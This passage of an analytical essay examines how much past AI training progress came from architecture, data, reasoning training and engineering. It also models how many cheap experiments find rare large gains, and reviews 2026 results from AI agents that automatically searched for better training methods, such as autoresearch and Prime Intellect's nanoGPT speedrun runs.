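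Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past data improvements look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training on different data and checking how the model performs. If so, a large share of the measured progress came from work that AI systems can do without unusual research taste. But Patel and Han warn that most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web scrape, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by selecting from a fixed stock.

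Gundlach is less convinced that the quality of the text was decisive. GPT-2's developers probably trained on a small dataset ten times over or more, while people who reproduce GPT-2 today go through a larger one once. He estimates that better text alone gave a 2x to 4x gain, and that better text and better use of it together gave around 10x or more at some scales. Avoiding repetition and choosing the right amount of data are changes to the training recipe, and someone who classified them that way would credit much less of the same progress to data.

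### Byrnes's five categories

In February 2026 Byrnes divided the progress of language models into five categories, only two of which he could put numbers on:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts models | Up to about 10x since 2018, besides the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer passages | Versions of attention that need less memory | Very important, no number |
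| Optimizations for one setup | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, 3x over a later one |
| Data | Expert-written text, learning from larger models | Important, no number |
| Not really efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

Byrnes's 10x estimate combines about 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a guess of 2x for everything they left out. A 10x gain over eight years is roughly 30% a year. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert, and an earlier version put the figure at 3x to 5x.

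He raised it after readers objected. One reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that Muon alone gave a gain of about 2x. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the recent innovations were important but fell outside the paper's period, which ends in mid-2023. So the list doesn't contradict the reconstruction, but it makes extending the two-innovation result to the years after mid-2023 risky.

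Optimizations are a separate category because their gains are limited. A chip can't run at more than 100% of its speed, and a number can't take up less than one bit. New hardware keeps creating more optimization work, but Byrnes doesn't think this work can give 10x every two years indefinitely.

Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat now gets a higher score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

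Byrnes suggests that this 600x gain is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from better data. Without hardware, the gain is 100x, and better data accounts for 45% of that on a log scale. His estimates are consistent with the total, but this doesn't confirm them, because many other sets of four numbers multiply to 600. Gundlach, for example, estimates that hardware had already become about 10x cheaper per operation by 2024, which would leave only 60x for everything else.

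### The dispute over Amodei's 4x a year

Amodei guesses that efficiency improves about 4x a year, which is much faster than this. Sustained for seven years, that rate would give a gain of 16,000x. Byrnes thinks Amodei must have meant at least 3,000x over that period, since just three of the "very large" 10x multipliers would give 1,000x. He finds a gain that large implausible for models that have been Transformers all along.

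His main explanation is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. Amodei might record this as a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, but an outsider would see only a company with more chips running at the same 60%. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in chips would count the same progress twice.

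Some readers defended Amodei by pointing out that he was guessing the rate in early 2025, and that the rate could have been much lower in earlier years. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised by a large acceleration, because there must have been more easy improvements to find in 2020. Another reader had always assumed that compute multipliers included better data. Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording supports that, though he agrees that including data would make Amodei's number more believable.

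Amodei's 4x figure may also include efficiency and hardware. Just before giving it, he says that an older estimate of 1.68x a year leaves both out. If his figure does include them, it isn't an estimate of algorithmic progress alone and is easier to reconcile with the 2.5x a year for nanochat.

The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives an even higher best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This includes gains from data and post-training. The essay acknowledges that 10x a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms are not that different, and tentatively attributes much of that gain to better data and scale-dependent innovations. The disagreement with Byrnes is smaller than it looks, because Byrnes's 30% a year deliberately leaves out data and the gains from using the Transformer at larger scale.

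### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is the strongest candidate for a large innovation since 2023, but none of the pretraining measurements include it. It teaches a model to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and programming tasks, and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that succeed. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that reasoning training was equivalent to about a 10x increase in training compute.

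If we add reasoning training to Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction as a 10x gain, it accounts for 22% of the new total log gain, behind the Transformer at 56% and ahead of the Chinchilla correction at 13%. This comparison is rough because reasoning training isn't meant to reduce pretraining loss. Its gain has to be measured with tests of ability, and it will be much larger for math than for recalling facts. Epoch AI also notes that companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining to establish a trend.

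Reasoning training has the same counting problem as the Transformer. Millidge calls it the main truly algorithmic improvement of recent years but says it depends vitally on data. It became practical once language models could solve some of the problems without it, because it works by reinforcing successes. A model that solves one problem in ten gets 100 times as many successes to learn from as one that solves one in a thousand. Earlier pretraining therefore deserves some of the credit, and so do the people who wrote the problems. One of Byrnes's readers argued that it is hard to say whether the method or the data caused more of the progress, because the problems would have been useless without the method.

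### Engineering that makes large runs possible

Some engineering work has a measured gain of about 1x or less, although leading models couldn't exist without it. The original Transformer needs so much memory for long passages that the chips would sit idle nearly all the time. According to Byrnes, a 2019 change to attention fixed this but made models somewhat worse at any given passage length, and later versions recovered most of the loss. In an ablation on short passages, the 2019 change would appear only to make models worse.

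The same is true of the work that keeps large clusters running efficiently. One of Byrnes's readers collected figures on the share of their theoretical speed that chips reach during training. It was 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 chips for Google's PaLM in 2022, and around 40% on 16,000 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. These year-to-year figures show almost no gain from the engineers' work. But if the share would have dropped to 4% on 16,000 chips without that work, keeping it at 40% was worth 10x, as much as Amodei's very large multipliers. The 4% is invented, and finding the real figure would be expensive because it would require running a modern cluster with 2019 software.

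## When many cheap experiments find rare large gains

A simple model of research treats each experiment as a random draw from a distribution of idea values. How much an AI system gains by running ten times as many experiments depends on the tail of that distribution.

### The best of n draws

A typical value for the best of n draws is the value v that one draw in n exceeds. If idea values follow a power law with minimum m and exponent a, then n · (m/v)^a = 1, which gives

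v = m · n^(1/a).

If the values are exponential with mean μ, then n · e^(−v/μ) = 1, which gives

v = μ · ln n.

If gains follow a power law with tail exponent a = 2, running ten times as many experiments makes the largest gain found about 3.2 times larger. If the tail is exponential, the same increase adds about 2.3 times the mean gain to the largest one found, regardless of how many experiments came before.

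| Draws | Power law, a = 1 | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 3 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 22 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 13.8 |

The power-law columns are in multiples of the minimum, and the exponential column is in multiples of the mean. Going from 100 to 1,000 exponential draws improves the best find by 50%, but going from 100,000 to a million improves it by only 20%.

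The two formulas can describe the same ideas in different units. If compute multipliers follow a power law with a = 3, their log gains are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/3. Running ten times as many experiments then makes the best multiplier about 2.2 times as large, which adds 0.77 to its log gain.

The best idea matters most when a lab can use only one, as with rival architectures. If the lab can combine all the ideas, the total log gain grows in proportion to the number of experiments, at least until the ideas overlap or run out.

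### What the tail means for economic growth

Economists have used this model to explain long-run growth. Over about four decades, the number of researchers in the United States grew sixfold, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains this with a model in which researchers sample possible production techniques at random. A breakthrough, which leads to a patent, has to beat the best technique so far, so breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances.

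The steady patenting doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, because draw n has a 1/n chance of being the best so far whatever the tail looks like. Sixfold growth over forty years is 4.6% a year, and if the total number of draws also grows at that rate, each technique has a breakthrough about once every 22 years. Keeping up this pace takes more researchers every year.

Productivity growth does depend on the tail. Under a power law with a = 2, 4.6% more draws a year improve the best technique by about 2.3% a year, indefinitely. Under an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds a constant amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks. Kortum's model therefore produces steady exponential growth only if the tail is a power law.

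Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that thin tails can still produce exponential growth if the number of draws grows much faster than exponentially. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients can form 2^N combinations. If the value of each combination is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean μ, the best value is about μ · N · ln 2, so it grows exponentially if N does.

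A lab still has to find the good combinations. Twenty optional changes to a training recipe give about a million versions, and thirty give about a billion. With 10,000 experiments, a lab could test about 1% of the million or 0.001% of the billion. Unless it can rule out most combinations without testing them, it gets only 10,000 draws from the distribution of gains. With an exponential tail, it can expect the largest gain it finds to be only about nine times the mean.

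### Why heavy tails favour small tests

When gains are heavy-tailed, progress can depend on a few rare discoveries. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that heavy tails can favour trying many ideas in small tests over choosing ideas carefully and testing each one thoroughly.

In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares them with others who see the old version. Azevedo and colleagues imagine a company with many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. A test on n users measures an idea's true value plus random noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The company adopts every idea it expects to help, given the test result and its experience with earlier ideas.

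When the tail is thin and users are scarce, the company does best with a few large tests, because most ideas have small effects and a small test is too noisy to tell the good ones from the bad. When the tail is very heavy, a few huge successes account for most of the value and stand out even in a small test, so the company does best by running many small tests.

The dividing line is a power-law exponent of 3. *A/B Testing* (2018), an early draft of the paper, gives a rough argument for this. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that score at least five standard errors above the average. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true value is more than seven standard errors above it. Under a power law, the total value of the ideas above a threshold T is proportional to T^(−(a − 1)). The threshold is itself proportional to 1/√n, so a test on n users has a value proportional to n^((a − 1)/2).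 Dividing N users equally among k tests gives a total value proportional to

k · (N/k)^((a − 1)/2), or k^((3 − a)/2) for a fixed N.

Running more, smaller tests therefore raises the total value if a is below 3 and lowers it if a is above 3. With a = 1.15, a test with a tenth of the users has 84% of the value of the large test, so ten small tests are worth 8.4 times as much as one large one. With a = 5, the small test has only 1% of the value, so ten are worth a tenth as much as the large one. This approximation works only for fairly small tests, and the company needs enough equally good ideas to fill the extra tests.

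### The evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail of the distribution of effects from 1,466 tests on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The average test had 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change moved it by 0.001%, while the best result was a gain of 1.5%. A gain of 1% would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

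The estimated exponent was 1.15 in the 2018 draft. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), an overview by four of the same researchers, uses a later estimate of 1.31. Both estimates are far below 3. Other short-term measures gave similar exponents, but two long-term measures of how much people use Bing had exponents of about 4. The best size for a test can therefore depend on what the company is trying to improve.

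The draft calculates that testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise the gains by 18.5%. The rough formula gives 18.4%, since 1.2^0.925 is about 1.184. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter post, quotes a later version in which the increase is 17% and the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

Heavy tails also affect how far to trust a result. The 2019 overview explains that because most ideas do almost nothing, a modest success is probably luck, while a very large one is probably real. A company that assumed a thin tail would discount the large success far too much.

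The draft warns against applying the Bing estimate to newer products or other fields. Faulty experiments can also create a false heavy tail, because a few large errors look like a few great ideas. Azevedo and colleagues removed tests that showed signs of faults. The 2019 overview also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

Small tests can be the right choice even without heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted bell curves to the effects of ideas in three testing programs at Netflix. They still concluded that Netflix should run many more tests with fewer users each, if extra tests cost nothing. With a bell curve, one test size gives the most value per user, and a company with more users than that should start another test instead of enlarging the first. The advice to run a single large test applies only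 if users are very scarce.

### From search engines to AI training

The result for A/B tests assumes that the values of adopted ideas add up. Gains in AI training multiply, so the natural quantity to add is the log gain. If the multipliers follow a power law with a = 2, their log gains follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is too thin to favour small tests, even though the multipliers themselves look heavy-tailed enough. The argument would favour small tests only if the log gains followed a power law with an exponent below 3, and the historical list of innovations is too short to establish that.

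But small AI experiments may be much less noisy than Bing's. In the 2019 overview's example, the noise in a test with 20 million users is about seven times the scale of a typical effect. If a pair of short training runs measured a compute-equivalent gain with an error of 5% (an invented figure), a 1.2x gain would be nearly four times the error on a log scale, and a 6x gain would be 36 times. One pair of runs would be enough to detect the large gain, so the lab would do better to try another idea than to repeat the test.

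Very small gains need a lot of testing. With the same 5% error, measuring a 1% improvement to within a third of its size would take about 225 pairs of runs. If a lab tested 1,000 worthless ideas once each, the best would appear to give about 1.18x by luck, roughly the same as Amodei's small multipliers. An automated system that collects small improvements therefore has to use much of its compute to repeat experiments, while one that looks for 6x gains can ignore anything near 1.2x.

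All this assumes that the small test is noisy but right on average. An A/B test on fewer users meets this condition, because it measures the same effect on the same kind of user. A training run on a smaller model may not, since it measures the gain at a different scale, and repeating the run reduces the noise without correcting for any difference between scales.

### The idea has to be among the draws

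The formulas for the best of n draws also assume that the draws are independent. A thousand experiments could consist of 50 variants of each of 20 ideas. If the variants of an idea are all about equally good, the experiments are effectively 20 draws. With a = 2, the best of 20 draws is typically 4.5 times the minimum, compared with 32 times for the best of 1,000.

An automated system may almost never propose some ideas. If one proposal in a million is a new approach as good as the Transformer, a lab that tests 1,000 proposals has a 0.1% chance of including one, and a lab that tests 10,000 has a 1% chance. If the system only proposes changes to existing Transformers, it has no chance of finding a replacement for them, however many proposals the lab tests.

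Drawing from a wider distribution can help more than drawing more often, even if the average idea gets worse. Suppose the values of a lab's usual ideas follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10,000 will be worth about 3.9 on average. If more unusual ideas follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of only 100 will be worth about 4.0 on average. The 2018 draft similarly recommends that companies bring forward more ideas that are worse on average but more variable.

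It may be hard to know in advance which unusual ideas to include. Bing's experimenters say that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas". This supports testing more of the ideas people already have, and is relevant to how much research taste could add. But an engineer thought each idea in the Bing data was worth proposing, so the data don't show how changes picked at random from all possible changes to a search engine would perform.

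### Would a small test have revealed the Transformer?

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, but it is already large in very small experiments. Forethought estimates the gain at about 6x at 10^15 FLOP and 28x at 10^17. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so even at a small fraction of that speed, one chip could run thousands of 10^15 FLOP experiments in a day. A lab that was already considering the Transformer would therefore not have needed a large training run to see that it was promising.

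However, these measurements benefit from hindsight. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes before their main experiments, and used settings that other researchers had worked out over several years. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with the older SGD optimizer when each training step used more than 128 text passages. Someone who first tried the Transformer with SGD and that many passages per step could easily have concluded that the architecture didn't work.

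Finding the right settings is a larger obstacle than lacking the newer components. The refinements that Gundlach and colleagues removed to make their older Transformer gave a combined gain of only about 1.3x, so a well-tuned early version would still have beaten the LSTM by a wide margin.

Changing one setting can make a large difference to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues' best small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that an earlier study recommended, and 5.9 without dropout. On their LSTM scaling curve, lowering the loss that much would take roughly eight times as much compute. A badly chosen setting can therefore hide a gain as large as the Transformer's at this scale, or make a useless change look like a major discovery if the baseline has the bad setting.

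A larger test is more likely to reveal an improvement despite a poor implementation. Suppose poor tuning makes a first attempt at a Transformer ten times less efficient than it could be. At 10^15 FLOP it would look worse than the LSTM, with a gain of 0.6x, but at 10^17 FLOP it would still show a gain of 2.8x. Forethought makes this point by imagining a world that reached 2026 without discovering the Transformer. Even a terrible implementation would be an obvious improvement there, because it might still be 100x better than an LSTM, rather than 1,000x.

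A lab with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between testing more ideas and running larger tests. With 10^20 FLOP, it can run 100,000 tests of 10^15 FLOP each or 1,000 tests of 10^17. The smaller tests cover a hundred times more ideas but may reject a good one because it was poorly tuned. The lab could also screen ideas at the smaller size first, trying several settings for each, but with 100 settings per idea it could screen only 1,000 ideas, the same number as with the larger tests.

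### A correction that small tests can get backwards

The Chinchilla correction is much harder to detect from a single small test, because the old and new rules nearly agree between about 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP the correction gives a 2.6x gain, but the gain comes from using a larger model. Kaplan's rule prescribes 1.7 million parameters at that budget, while the best split uses about 10 million. At large budgets, the rule's models are too large instead. A researcher who tested only at 10^16 FLOP would find a real improvement and wrongly conclude that large training runs also need bigger models than Kaplan's rule prescribes.

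A series of small tests could reveal the correct trend. Between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, the best model size grows about 8-fold, but it would grow 29-fold under Kaplan's rule. This difference shows up well below the budgets where the correction becomes useful. But Kaplan's team had also fitted a trend across many budgets, and more runs with the same mistakes in parameter counting and warm-up would only have made them more confident in the wrong trend.

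An automated system should therefore compare how quickly the old and new methods improve with compute, as well as which one is ahead. This takes more compute than a single test, because both methods have to be run at several budgets with good settings at each. The comparison works well for a change like the Transformer, whose gain rises almost fivefold between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. It works less well for mixture-of-experts models if Krajewski and colleagues are right that their gain only doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP. Small errors in tuning could easily hide a gain that grows by about 15% for each tenfold rise in compute.

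### Ideas that help only small models

A small test can also make an idea look better than it is. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering the training data helps at small compute budgets but becomes less useful as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If this holds widely, an automated lab that chose its data with small models could build a worse training set for its largest model, and the large gains from better data in small experiments, such as Patel and Han's 12x, may not carry over to leading models.

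A gain that shrinks even slowly with scale can become a loss. Suppose a change improves compute efficiency by 2x at 10^18 FLOP, and this multiplier shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. It falls to about 1x at 10^21 FLOP and about 0.5x at 10^24, where using the change would roughly double the compute needed. A lab that ranked thousands of ideas by their results at 10^18 FLOP would rank this one above a change that gives 1.5x at every scale.

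Testing more ideas doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. The top of a long list will contain ideas that happen to suit small models well, along with ideas that are good at any size. The lab needs larger follow-up tests to separate them. Each of these takes far more compute, but the lab only has to run them on the ideas that did well in the first round.

This removes false successes with little compute, but it can't recover good ideas that the first round rejected. Reasoning training might be one of these, because a model too small to solve any of the problems has no successes to learn from. Forethought thinks the method probably depends strongly on scale, though it says there is no conclusive evidence. A lab can at least test new versions of the method on a capable model it has already trained, without repeating the pretraining.

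### The dispute over transfer from small to large models

Josephson argues that the most important innovations have needed large amounts of compute to show their benefits, which would make it harder for AI systems to speed up their own development without more hardware. He separates improvements that help small models from those that help little, or even do harm, until the model is large. Layer normalization is in the first group because it sped up even the much smaller networks of 2016.

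His clearest example of the second group is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. In 2019, its inventor tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so the benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. But Josephson and his co-authors put its compute-equivalent gain in training at 1x, meaning no gain, so a lab that measured only training compute would have missed the benefit at any model size. To notice it, researchers had to measure memory use or predict that memory would become a bottleneck.

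Josephson also includes the Transformer in this group, but the argument for it is weaker. He and his colleagues tested only one model size, about 165 million parameters, and relied on earlier papers to decide which innovations depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer has a substantial advantage even in tiny models. An innovation can give most of its benefit at large scale and still be easy to recognise at small scale.

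Tom Davidson, the lead author of the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are now fewer training runs at the frontier. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s and are small only compared with the largest training runs.

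Davidson and Josephson could both be right about different innovations. The Transformer supports Davidson's view, as long as someone tunes it well, and multi-query attention supports Josephson's. The Chinchilla correction is in between, because small experiments contain the necessary information but are easy to misread. None of these cases shows that a lab has to train a full-size model to discover a large improvement, although it might want to train one before relying on the improvement.

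### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers actually used. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the training runs in the paper that introduced each one. Some of the estimates are:

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
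| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and a similar share could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

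But the count weights every innovation equally. The Transformer, which accounts for by far the largest share of the measured log gain in pretraining, fits easily under both limits. The Chinchilla paper used far more compute than GPT-2's training did. If a limit had blocked Chinchilla and allowed the Transformer, labs would have kept most of the measured gain, but this result depends heavily on whether the limit allows one innovation.

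Researchers also sometimes use much more compute than they need. Today, a test at 10^15 FLOP is enough to show that the Transformer has a large advantage over the LSTM, but the Transformer paper used about 40,000 times as much. The original team was training full translation systems and comparing many versions of the design, and didn't yet know the best settings. Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

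But his figures leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper. If a team had tried 100 ideas to find the Transformer, each using the same amount of compute, the search would have taken 4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the limit based on GPT-2. The figures also leave out the earlier research that each innovation built on and most of the later work to confirm that it helps larger models.

A quarter of the innovations required a negligible number of operations but a substantial amount of hardware. These were mostly better ways to divide the same calculations among many chips. Because the mathematical result doesn't change, researchers can check it in a few steps, without training a whole model. But they may need hundreds or thousands of chips to see whether the method makes a large cluster faster. An AI system with a small share of a cluster could write and check the code, but it couldn't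 measure the benefit until it had access to the rest of the cluster.

Among innovations that used substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. Researchers may be running out of small-scale ideas, or they may simply use more compute because they have it. Barnett's data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the trend continued, the median innovation of this kind would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025.

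## What automated researchers have found so far

By late 2026, several groups had let AI systems search for better training methods largely on their own and published how much the systems tried and how much they gained. Most gains were small. The few large ones came from starting points that lacked a standard component or that people had done little to optimise.

Automated search is older than language models that can write code. In neural architecture search, researchers define a set of possible network designs, and an algorithm chooses which ones to train, for example by repeatedly varying the best design so far. The search can't find anything outside that set, but it has produced useful refinements. In 2021, Google researchers found through automated search that squaring the output of a Transformer's activation function makes training more efficient. METR lists this change among the known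 techniques used in early nanoGPT speedrun records.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) proposed giving an AI agent a small but real language model training setup and leaving it to experiment. *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the loop. The agent reads the results of earlier experiments, edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures its loss. It keeps the change if the loss is lower than before, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. A person writes the instructions, and the agent can edit only one file.

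In the best-known run, the agent did about 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes, a hit rate of just under 3% (Kahn 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

This is a 1.12x gain, or an average of about 0.6% on a log scale for each of the 20 kept changes. The total is smaller than one of Amodei's "small" 1.2x multipliers. The published figures don't give the gain from each change, so one may account for much of the total, and others may have passed the test by luck.

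People had set the earlier records on the same code, which allows a direct comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Gain | Share of log gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 29 | Starting point | 3.04 | | |
| February 2 | Lower-precision arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04x | 8% |
| February 5 | Twice as much text per training step | 2.76 | 1.05x | 10% |
| March 3 | New training data | 2.02 | 1.37x | 60% |
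| March 9 | The agent's 20 changes | 1.80 | 1.12x | 22% |

Switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, gave nearly three times the log gain of the agent's 20 changes. Karpathy had tried several other datasets, always with worse results, before another contributor discovered that this one helped. The agent's failure to find something similar is weak evidence about its judgement, though. The public version of autoresearch keeps the data fixed, and if the private version Karpathy used did the same, the agent could not change it.

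Most of the changes the agent found were corrections. The survey lists fixes for a missing scaling factor in attention, overly cautious limits on how far back attention could reach, and poor optimizer settings. It describes these fixes as already known but not applied to nanochat. Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented automated machine learning, a family of methods that includes architecture search. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and use the internet. But he acknowledged in a Hacker News comment that, without more specific instructions, the agent tends to do something like tuning settings.

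Nanochat's rules also limit what counts as a success. A change has to work for models of other sizes, and Karpathy may reject one that makes the code much more complicated, even if it is effective.

The same kind of loop can produce a much larger total gain from equally small steps. Shopify's CEO, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Willison reports that dozens of small optimizations made Liquid 53% faster. The survey counts 93 automated changes, so the average gain was less than 1% per change. Liquid isn't an AI system, but this example shows how much small steps can add up when a program has many inefficiencies left.

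### One large gain, then a plateau

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave an agent a more open problem and far fewer experiments. The agent had to improve an unusual image classifier, a Transformer whose attention compares the features the network has computed instead of comparing parts of the image. Over ten weeks, it tested a little over 100 ideas one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. A typical run took two and a half hours.

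For most of the project the agent kept about a third of its ideas, roughly ten times the hit rate of autoresearch. But its gains shrank quickly. The first 42 ideas fall into three groups, with gains measured in percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images:

| Ideas | Kept | Average gain per kept idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
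| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

The first idea raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, which was 80% of the total gain of 26.9 points. Accuracy points exaggerate its share because later ideas had fewer errors left to remove. The first idea cut the error rate from 30.3% to 8.9%, and the later ones cut it to 3.4%. On a log scale, the first idea contributed 56% of the reduction.

It wasn't a new discovery either. The agent added a feedforward layer, a small network that does further processing after attention. The starting design lacked such layers, but ordinary Transformers have had them since 2017. The classifier also grew from 1.7 million to 6 million parameters during the first 42 ideas, so part of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than from innovation.

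The long plateau ended when Safdar and Saadeldin let the agent search published papers and code, explicitly allowed it to change the code, and told it to base its ideas on the literature. They made these changes at the same time, so it is impossible to say which helped. The share of ideas that changed the code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%, which removed nearly a third of the remaining errors.

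Access to papers gave the agent different ideas to try, but the individual gains didn't get larger. Excluding the first idea, each kept idea added an average of 0.29 points before the agent had access and 0.19 points after.

### How a keep-or-discard rule produces small steps

Safdar and Saadeldin think the agent's tendency to make small changes came mainly from the rules they gave it. After each experiment, the agent either kept the change and built on it or went back to the best design so far. This is hill climbing, a search method that accepts any improvement and rejects any change that makes the result worse.

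Such a search can't get through a temporary drop in performance to reach a later gain. Like the lab in the earlier example that compared two approaches too soon, it rejects a new architecture that would overtake the old one only after further refinement. It also can't combine two changes that are each harmful alone but helpful together.

The rule doesn't explain everything the agent did. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed several cautious ones in a row, even though the rules allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to a few well-known papers. Late in the project, it wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another variation on the current one. Of its last 18 ideas, tested on a much larger image collection, it kept only two, for a total gain of 0.26 points.

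To counter this, Safdar and Saadeldin suggest developing several designs in parallel and requiring an entirely new mechanism every so many experiments, but they haven't tested either idea. They also judged how much the rules and the agent were each to blame from a single run, and a second run with the same agent could have gone quite differently. No human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison.

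In the same run, three of the agent's earlier decisions about training settings turned out to be wrong when it moved to a model with nearly four times as many parameters and a dataset with more categories. For instance, removing one safeguard against overfitting had helped the small model but hurt the larger one. The agent rechecked its settings only after people told it to.

### Ten thousand runs on one problem

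The largest public searches have used a newer track of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Its rules fix the architecture and the data, so these searches could only find improvements to the optimizer, the starting values and related settings.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks in which two agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. One agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The best result was 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on.

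Prime Intellect also tried requiring novelty in one part of the project, where every idea had to pass a check that it wasn't just a recombination of public methods and earlier attempts. The agents produced many ideas this way but couldn't get any of them to beat the baseline.

Some of these ideas may be better than their tests showed. Agents didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, although much of the improvement can come at the end. Poor tuning could have hidden a good optimizer here, just as it could have hidden the Transformer's advantage in a small experiment.

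By August 2026, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a second experiment with 18 models and 153 runs, this time without internet access. Each agent had eight H200 chips and started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best result for some of the models was:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
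| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

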